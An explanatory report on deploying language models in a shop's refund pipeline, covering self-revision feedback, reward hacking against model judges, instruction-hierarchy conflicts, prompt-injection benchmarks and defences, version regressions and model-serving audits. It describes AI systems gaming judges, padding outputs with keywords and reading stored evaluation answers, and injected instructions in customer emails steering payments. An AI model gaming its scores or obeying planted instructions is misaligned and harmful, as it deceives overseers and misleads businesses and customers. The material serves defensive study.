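Models don't always make good use of detailed feedback. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, gave nine leading models 200 tool-use tasks with strict rules. A rule might limit the number of tool calls, require authorisation before the model reads certain data, or specify words for the final answer. After every step, a program checked the rules and reported any violations to the model in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations. The other models each corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

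The researchers counted the tasks that each model finished without breaking any rule and those it finished after repairing its violations. These are the results with extended reasoning turned on:

| Model | Finished with no violation | Finished in total |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2 followed the rules best on the first attempt, but Claude Opus 4.6 finished more tasks because it recovered better. A developer whose harness has good checks might therefore choose a different model than a developer without checks would. Some unrepaired violations are weak evidence of a model's ability to revise, because a model that has used up its permitted steps may have no way to recover.

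Ye and colleagues found that extended reasoning sometimes led models to spoil correct values while fixing the ones the checker had flagged. A harness can limit this by accepting changes only to the flagged field. If the checker flags the refund amount, the shop's software could keep the customer's name, order number and decision from the previous draft.

A score can guide revision when no answer is simply right or wrong. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses programming problems in which better solutions earn more points. Four models revised their programs for four hours, receiving the results of a public evaluation after each attempt. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points, and the best model, o4-mini-high, reached a rating in the top 12% of human competitors. The models had more time and attempts than in the one-shot test, so feedback may account for only part of the gain. None of these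 experiments included a GPT-6 model, and current models may use such feedback better.

### Feedback from an imperfect scorer

Tests and rule checkers measure definite properties, but developers often use a model to judge the tone of a reply or the quality of an essay. The judge's scores can rise without any improvement in the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The problem first became familiar from training, where a program adjusts a model's weights to raise a score. It can also happen with fixed weights, when the model is given its scores and rewrites its text to raise them.

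Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played two roles:

1. As judge, it read the essay, marked it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements.
2. As author, it rewrote the essay using the marks and suggestions.
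3. The new version went back to the judge, for five rounds in all.

Three people then marked each version using the same written criteria. They did not know which round a version came from, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. As GPT-3.5 revised the essays, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of marks improved steadily. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the problem was milder because the human marks rose in the later rounds.

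A second GPT-3.5 judge saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore mark the essays sensibly, and the shared conversation seems to have skewed the first judge's marks. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. The judge's marks differed clearly from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, but the difference was statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

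This suggests making each judgment in a new call that contains only the current draft and the criteria. The precaution is easy to take, but it is less certain to work than it seems. The second judge never gave the author any feedback, so the author had no chance to adapt to its preferences. The comparison of different histories is also weak evidence, because finding a significant gap in one condition but not in another does not show that the two gaps differ.

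The score can also come from the outside world. Pan and colleagues describe a separate 2024 study, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic. The score may have measured engagement well enough, but it left out toxicity. Similarly, a shop that revised its replies to reduce follow-up emails might discourage customers with valid complaints. The people in the tweet experiment were simulated, so it shows more about how the problem could arise than how large it would be on a real network.

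The same thing has since happened in a system that revises prompts automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge model that marked how well an agent explained its decisions. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimising program rewrote the agent's prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed paragraph full of them. The marks went up, although the paragraph added nothing. In earlier runs, agents with access to files could find stored results from previous evaluations and read the answers.

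Tuning the judge did not solve the problem. Wahi adjusted the judge's prompt on 15 examples until it agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of them, but on the full set of 54 it agreed on only 51.9%. These are one developer's observations of one system, so they show how an optimiser can exploit its judge but not how often this happens. A developer could find this kind of exploit by reading a few of the highest-scoring outputs.

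A judge that chooses between drafts may have simpler biases, such as favoring whichever draft is listed first. Reitich had a Qwen model choose among four answers to each of 200 arithmetic problems. The judge chose the original answer 79% of the time when it was listed first. After Reitich shuffled the order, the judge still chose the first answer listed 67.5% of the time but chose the original only 28% of the time. Much of its apparent preference for the original had therefore been a preference for the first position. Shuffling helped when the original was wrong and a right alternative was available, but did harm when no alternative was better.

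For the shop, the safest use of a model judge is on matters that can't change the payment. The judge could suggest friendlier wording while ordinary code keeps the refund amount and the decision fixed. Staff could then mark a random sample of first and final drafts without knowing which was which. The shop would need this check because it couldn't tell from the judge's own marks whether the judge had started rewarding the wrong thing.

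## Tests with conflicting or hostile text in the prompt

The refund system's prompts mix text from people with different authority, the developer who writes the policy and the stranger who writes the email. Ordinary software can send a database command separately from the customer's name it is looking up, so that nothing in the name can act as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The provider's software labels each piece of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, but then joins the labels and text into one sequence of tokens. Whether the model follows a sentence as an instruction depends on what it learned in training about labels, position and wording.

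Providers train their models to rank instructions by role. In the usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. The ranking is a learned tendency, so the model can misapply it.

If the refund system's first call follows an instruction planted in the customer's email, it may add a false claim that favours the customer to the facts it extracts. The second call applies the policy to these facts, with nothing to show that the claim came from the customer. The error then spreads as an accidental one would, except that the customer chose it for its effect on the payment. The first call can't pay anyone, but it can still affect the payment because a later call relies on its output.

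### Conflicts without an attacker

Many conflicts involve no attack. For example, a system prompt might forbid the model to name competitors, and a customer might ask which other shops sell a particular kettle. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In 499 of them, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the rest, the user makes a harmless request, but a tool returns text with a contrary instruction.

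A model that breaks a rule may be unable to follow it even without a conflict, so the researchers also ran 365 conflict-free tasks. The models passed more than 96% of them. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design in six languages, comparing results with and without the lower-ranked instruction.

On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with the user, and followed the user's request in 69.6% of cases where it conflicted with text from a tool. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns compare results under a system prompt with no warning about text from tools and one with a detailed warning.

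| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool text, no warning | User over tool text, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite did about equally badly. The warning nearly solved the problem for one but hardly helped the other, so developers have to test it on the model they use. Stronger wording in the system prompt also helped when user messages conflicted with it. Adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of conflicts.

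The kind of instruction mattered too. The models resisted 94.0% of the time when text from a tool told them to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4% of the time when it told them to misreport the contents of a document. This pattern is bad for a chain like the shop's, because the first call has no tools to misuse but could mislead the later calls by misreporting.

Most of the planted instructions were harmless, such as a change of language, so these rates measure how models rank instructions, not how often models do damage. Developers also can't use the two averages to decide whether to label a customer's email as user text or tool text, because the averages cover different conflicts.

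Some models don't follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that gave conflicting instructions about format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some the role made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user.

A model judge can have the same weakness. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judges that compared two replies tended to prefer the one that followed the user and broke the system prompt. Most judges did significantly worse than guessing on a group of examples where such conflicts were frequent. If the shop's fourth call behaves like this, it may approve a reply because the reply gives the customer what he asked for.

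Recent models do far better on their providers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.99% against users who try to override higher-ranked instructions. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the model may have been unusually well prepared for them.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

In tests of indirect prompt injection, an attacker controls only some material that the model reads while it works for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the model took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

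Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

These rates could overstate or understate the risk a developer faces. The participants saw the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a dishonest customer can't see the shop's prompts. But the average includes beginners and early drafts, and it counts every attempt that a participant didn't submit for judging as a failure.

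The demand for concealment was realistic. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often while also carrying out the planted instruction. A developer who monitored only whether the refund system finished its work would miss such attacks.

Gray Swan turned the competition's best attacks into a benchmark, which providers now use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI reports results on 1,810. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one attack works within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

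| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The safeguards differed, so small differences between the companies' results mean little. The Claude models ran without prompt injection filters but with the usual misuse filters, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to the older Opus 4.8. This rerouting made no visible difference, since attacks rarely succeeded on either model and did so at about the same rate. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

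The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. The refund system is most like the tool-use case. Screen control was also the weak point in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

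The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan test of strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100, more than thirteen times the single-attempt rate. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rates were probably lower because some scenarios are harder to break than others, so after repeated failures in one scenario, another failure is more likely.

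### Why a fixed set of attacks gives no upper limit

If none of 1,800 attacks succeeds, the success rate of similar attacks is below about 0.17%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker needs only one success, and the assumption fails if they read the replies and try something different.

The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios, and it found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers against the same model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that every model it tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, so an attack success rate measured this year may underestimate how often next year's attackers will succeed.

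A fixed set of attacks also favours models that the attacks weren't written for. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because participants tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means none of the attacks were tailored to Fable 5.1.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on which attacks and scenarios are in the test set, as results for Claude Opus 5 suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test's setup, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. In a separate browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if attackers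 use no new methods, that sample is too small to rule out that about 2% of similar scenarios are vulnerable.

These figures don't measure a particular business's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out. That chance also depends on how many people attack and what they can gain through the system.

### Training and filters

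Only the provider can train a closed model to rank instructions better, so customers can benefit from such training only by choosing a model that has had it. After OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini this way, the model's score on conflicts between system prompt and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these results under "No capability regressions", which understates the two declines.

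A filter inspects text entering or leaving the model. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, uses an input filter to look for planted instructions in what tools return and an output filter to block dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The filters do work at different points, but a single attack can be written to pass both, and the figures for Opus 4.6 show that safeguards may reduce the rate of successful attacks without eliminating them.

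A shop that calls the model directly can build its own filters, such as an extra call that checks incoming emails for instructions. This adds a call per email and will flag some honest customers' emails. The extra call's prompt also contains the hostile text, so an attacker can target that call too.

Several models can vote instead. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis, tested attacks on model judges. A committee of seven different models cut the attack success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. The 73.8% is for Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable open model in the study, so a team already using a stronger model would gain less from the seven calls.

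### Limiting what a call can trigger

A developer with black-box access has the most control over what happens after the model replies. Dziemian and colleagues recommend keeping untrusted text away from the part of a system that decides what to do next. Maloyan's thesis tests a set of such limits for agents that use tools. The main limits restrict each session to a fixed list of permitted tool calls and run any code the agent writes in an isolated environment. Together, the limits in the set cut the average attack success rate over 847 scenarios from 53.7% to 12.4%. Maloyan was testing defences from the same thesis, and 12.4% is still high for a system that pays out money.

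The shop can set tighter limits because its task is narrow. The first call, which reads the email, could have no tools and return only an order number and a complaint type from a fixed list. Ordinary code would reject anything else, check that the order belongs to the sender, and take the price and date from the order database. The decision call would never see the customer's words. An attacker could still make the first call choose the wrong complaint type, but a dishonest customer can do that anyway by falsely claiming that the kettle arrived cracked. The drawback is that complaints that fit no type have to go to staff.

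This design conflicts with the advice to give the checking call the original email so that it can catch misread facts, because the checker would then read the hostile text too. The shop can keep this design and follow that advice if the checker can stop a payment but not start or increase one, since a successful attack on the checker would then only remove a safeguard.

Requiring approval also limits the damage. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces where instructions were ambiguous and permissions confusing, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The tests did not involve prompt injection, and the policy is only text in the prompt. The shop could enforce the same rule in code by holding every refund above £100 until a member of staff approves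 it.

The harness can also limit repeated attempts. For Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts was 12 times as likely to succeed as one with a single attempt. Storing one decision per order keeps decisions consistent and also stops a customer from rewording a request until one version works.

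## Comparisons of the same prompt across model versions

To see what happens when a developer has to move prompts to a new model, researchers send the same prompts to two versions with the same settings and compare the answers. They can use two dated snapshots or call one alias on two dates. Snapshots are better because anyone can repeat the comparison while the provider keeps both available.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

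The best-known comparison is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both long out of date now. In one task, the models had to decide whether a number was prime. The researchers used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, which have smaller factors, and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The researchers also tried the same questions without the step-by-step instruction:

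| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, the length of "[No]". It classified about 99% of the numbers as composite. Half of them were, so its accuracy was close to 50%. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before working through the problem, so its answer could be wrong even when its reasoning was right. The June version wrote out its reasoning before answering.

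In a second task, the models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A whole number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, its average reply went from 2,164 characters to 10, and 67.6% of its answers changed.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that these results showed a change in behaviour and were not evidence of lost capability. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is slow and expensive, so companies don't repeat it for an update. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt.

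Narayanan and Kapoor were criticising the first version of the study, which used 500 numbers, all of them prime. A model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite. In their view, neither model could test whether a number was prime. In one reply, the March model listed all the divisors it needed to try, then gave an answer without doing the divisions.

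The 84.0% comes from the revised study, which included composite numbers, and is well above what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Both findings can be right, because the two studies used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that recognised only those composites and called everything else prime would score about 91%, so the March model's 84% is weak evidence that it could test for primes in general.

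Guessing explains the happy-number results less well. But the June model had stopped writing out its steps on those questions too, and another prompt might have brought them back. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a change in a model's behaviour can break a business's finished software, even if the model's ability stays the same. In the study's coding test, the June GPT-4 added text around its programs, and the share that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. The original test did not check whether the code was otherwise correct, but the extra text would have broken any software that ran the replies directly. Customers who called GPT-3.5 by its alias got the June snapshot automatically.

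### Changed formats in newer models

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found similar problems across seven Claude models, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts for password and login functions, data checks, and structured output such as JSON, and ran each by hand three to five times.

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the exception type in some programs. An exception is the signal a program sends when something goes wrong, and the surrounding software often handles each type differently. If the shop's software retries after a "missing value" exception but the new code sends an "invalid value" exception, the software won't retry. Opus 4.5 also wrapped some outputs in extra fields, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python. Database and login functions stayed stable.

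The study is too small to give failure rates. It also used Anthropic's website, where the researchers couldn't fix the model version or settings. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest that an undisclosed change to the service caused this, but with so few runs, random variation is at least as likely.

Providers announce some changes in advance. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for moving from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, requests that force the model to use a tool now return an error, and the model behaves differently in three ways when it works as an agent. The error is easier to deal with because it appears on the first call, while the differences in behavior may go unnoticed until somebody compares results from the two versions.

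### Gains that hide losses

Suppose the shop tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 emails, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The results could look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

After the update, the model correctly handled 100 emails it had previously got wrong, but failed on 50 it had previously got right. Researchers call these 50 new failures regressions or negative flips. They make up 5% of all 1,000 emails, or 6.25% of the 800 the old version got right, and studies differ in which percentage they report. If most of the 50 involve purchases in foreign currency, customers who make those purchases are now much worse off, even though average accuracy has improved.

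Some of these flips would have occurred without an update. If both versions get a particular email right 90% of the time, there is a 9% chance that the old version passes it and the new one fails it. The shop can estimate how many flips are random by running the old version twice and counting the emails that go from right to wrong.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found that the same model update made a model judge less accurate with one prompt and more accurate with another. The judge rated how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched a human's. With the direct prompt, the model simply gave a rating. With the other, it checked the passage against a list of questions, and the rating was derived from the results. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o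 Mini, accuracy with the direct prompt fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With the list of questions, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second.

With the direct prompt, this update had a regression rate of 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe that as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but it must be a share of all ratings. Losing 28% of the correct ones would have lowered accuracy by only about 16 points, and accuracy fell by about 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the ratings that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

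Smaller updates did less damage. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the rate with the direct prompt was 2.3%, some of which may be noise. The researchers ran each Gemini Flash version three times and found that its average accuracy hardly varied, but they do not report how often individual ratings changed.

To look for causes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions on ratings that had regressed. With the direct prompt, the most common diagnosis (31.3%) was that the newer version had given one detail too much weight. With the list of questions, 18.3% of the regressions had sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it. The researchers checked only 50 of nearly 12,000 diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was sometimes diagnosing its own errors.

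An update can also change which prompt is best. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for spotting toxic comments on five models from the GPT-3.5 family. On a set of 1,000 general comments, a detailed instruction was the most accurate prompt on the first four models. On the fifth, it was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than a short instruction with two examples. Only 41 of the comments were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would have been 95.9% accurate, higher than any prompt on any model. Accuracy was therefore a poor measure for this task, and the size of the differences is weak evidence of how useful the prompts were.

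### Predicting which answers an update will spoil

If a shop knew which emails an update put at risk, it could send only those to staff. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models. The table shows three of the updates on two of the six benchmarks. Its last column is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong.

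| Update | Task | Change in accuracy, in points | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School arithmetic | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| | Exam questions | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | School arithmetic | +35.6 | 4.9% |
| | Exam questions | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School arithmetic | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| | Exam questions | −0.6 | 29.1% |

The models had to answer the multiple-choice exam questions without reasoning first, and the old versions got only about 30% of them right. Some of the answers that the old versions got right and the new ones got wrong were probably lucky guesses, so the losses are less alarming than they look.

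The simplest warning sign is low confidence in the new model's answer. Sheng and Lu measured how often a spoiled answer looked riskier than an unspoiled one, where chance would give 50%. Low confidence scored 82% to 85% on exam questions that the old model had got right, but only 59% to 63% on all the exam questions, because models are also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. A business with live emails is in the second position, since it doesn't know which answers are right. Adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped for programming and harder mathematics, but no sign worked best for every task and update.

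Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they report in detail, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain came from a set of 164 programming problems, so it amounts to three extra solutions. Fallback gains so little because the old model gets some of those questions wrong when the new one would have got them right.

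Customers of a closed model that returns only text can't calculate most of these signs, but they can run both versions and compare the decisions. This catches every regression, because the two versions must disagree when a right decision turns into a wrong one. In the example with 1,000 emails, staff would have to read at least 150 emails to find the 50 regressions, because the 100 improvements are disagreements too. Each email also needs two calls, and the method stops working when the provider shuts down the old version.

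### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change to a system hasn't broken something that used to work. In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a bug. Ma and colleagues argue that failing an update over one error is too strict for language models, because almost every update makes a few correct answers wrong. In their study, this happened to at least one answer in 87.9% of the updates that raised accuracy. Overall accuracy is too coarse a test, since it can rise even when a group of similar cases gets worse. Ma and colleagues recommend testing these groups, called slices, and failing an update when a slice gets worse by more than a set amount.

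The shop could divide its test cases into slices for damaged goods, late parcels, foreign currency and missing order numbers. Chishti and colleagues suggest a different threshold for each kind of risk. In their example for a coding assistant, at least 95% of the database programs must pass their tests, all the structured output must have the right format, and no program may break a security rule. If the new version misses any threshold, the developer keeps the old version until somebody has reviewed the problem. Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

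The tests need more cases than developers might expect. If the update spoils 5% of emails in a slice, a test of 20 emails from that slice has a 36% chance of including no spoiled ones. Overall gains are also hard to confirm on a small set. With 100 emails, the update in the example would produce about ten improvements and five regressions. If an update were equally likely to help or harm each email it affected, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time.

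A model judge makes small changes harder to detect. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. On Verint's own test questions, its best judge accepted about 90% of right answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. At those rates, a five-point gain in accuracy raises the judge's score by less than three points. Verint had people grade a sample of answers and used the judge's error rates to correct the comparison.

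*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts of Tursio, a business search product, passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The developers had adjusted those prompts on GPT-4-32k until they passed, so the first figure was bound to be high. On the newer models, the prompts sometimes failed to sort results by date for questions about changes "over time", and GPT-4.5-preview added messages that the software couldn't read. The developers then rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1, spelling out rules the old model had inferred, and the rewritten prompts passed every test. Because the developers had seen the failures while rewriting, this second 100% is, like the first, not a fair estimate of how the prompts would perform on new questions.

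Tursio's developers recognised that their tests covered only the existing workload, so they added 110 questions based on real use, in three levels of difficulty, including some that were reworded or left something implicit. Even a set like this covers only the kinds of problem that someone has anticipated or already encountered.

### Adapting a prompt to a new model

A developer who finds regressions can rewrite the prompt by hand, as Tursio did, or have a program do it. Researchers at Amazon call the second option prompt translation. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, presented a method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It divides a prompt into three parts: the rules of the task, the required output structure, and conventions that depend on the provider, such as how to mark the sections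 of a prompt. The program then works as follows:

1. It reads the new model's documentation and notes its limits and preferred formats.
2. It keeps the rules of the task word for word and generates new versions of the other two parts.
3. It rejects any candidate whose output breaks the required format or a policy.
4. It scores the rest on a few examples and subtracts a penalty for unstable output.
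5. It checks the best candidate on other examples and goes back to the last working prompt if the new one does worse.

The researchers tested this on a set of 128,000 product records, from which the models had to extract details such as a laptop's screen size. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of extracted details that were right with the share of available details that the model found. These are the scores for prompts that used only text:

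| New model | Old prompt | Automatic translation | Prompt by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Nova Pro | 74.8% | 76.3% | – |
| Nova Premier | 77.5% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.3% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9% | 77.5% | – |

Translation matched the experts, but the old prompt trailed by at most 1.5 points. The larger reported gains, such as 2.9 points for Nova Pro, came from prompts that also included product images, which the old prompt did not use. On the two Claude models, the translated text prompts gained about 0.6 points and cost three times as much per request.

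The saving in labour is more impressive. Venkataraman and colleagues put the human work at two days per model instead of 60, with a total turnaround of one to six days. They give the same 60 days for all five models, which suggests that the figure is a rough estimate. They also conclude that a task's rules transfer reliably between models, but their method never changed those rules, so the experiment can't show whether changing them would have helped.

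Verint's experience supports the idea that format is the main obstacle. Two of its candidate models could not reliably produce the required output structure, and a third did so only after the developers added examples. Six of the nine remaining models were clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku when the old prompt was otherwise unchanged. Casey and colleagues then tried three ways of adapting the prompt to one of the six, Nova 2 Lite: following the provider's advice, using an Amazon tool, and using the optimiser MIPROv2. None of the new prompts was clearly better, and the one from the Amazon tool lowered accuracy by about three points on one of the two test sets. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) describes a later tool, which lets customers compare old and new prompts on up to five models.

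An optimised prompt can also make other models less accurate. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, the prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimised for lowered the accuracy of five others.

OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends replacing the model's name first and then changing only the prompts tied to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that another OpenAI guide recommends starting again from the shortest prompt that works, because old instructions often specify the process in more detail than the new model needs. The shop should first run the old prompt unchanged on the new model, so that it can tell whether a regression came from the model or from its own rewrite. It can then compare a short new prompt with the old one on the same emails, and keep the old one if the difference is too small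 to measure.

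## Audits of which model an interface serves

Each of the shop's requests names a model, and the reply usually includes a model name too. The provider fills in the name in the reply, so it is not evidence of which model produced it. The earlier comparisons of GPT-4 measured how accuracy changed between two named versions. An auditor checks whether requests for a single name always go to the same system, and whether that system is the one advertised.

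A company that serves a model may have reasons to alter it, most commonly to save money. Quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its replies. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A company might also fine-tune the model, add a hidden system prompt, or misconfigure its servers without noticing.

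### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

If the model is open, an auditor can download the published weights, run them, and compare the results with the service. Replies vary at random, so one different reply proves nothing, and the auditor has to compare whole collections. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem, a two-sample test:

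1. The auditor chooses some prompts. The researchers used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the text.
2. The auditor collects about ten replies to each prompt from the service and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
3. A program measures how alike two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
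4. It averages this count over pairs of trusted replies (A), pairs of service replies (B) and mixed pairs (C). The distance between the two sources is A + B − 2C.
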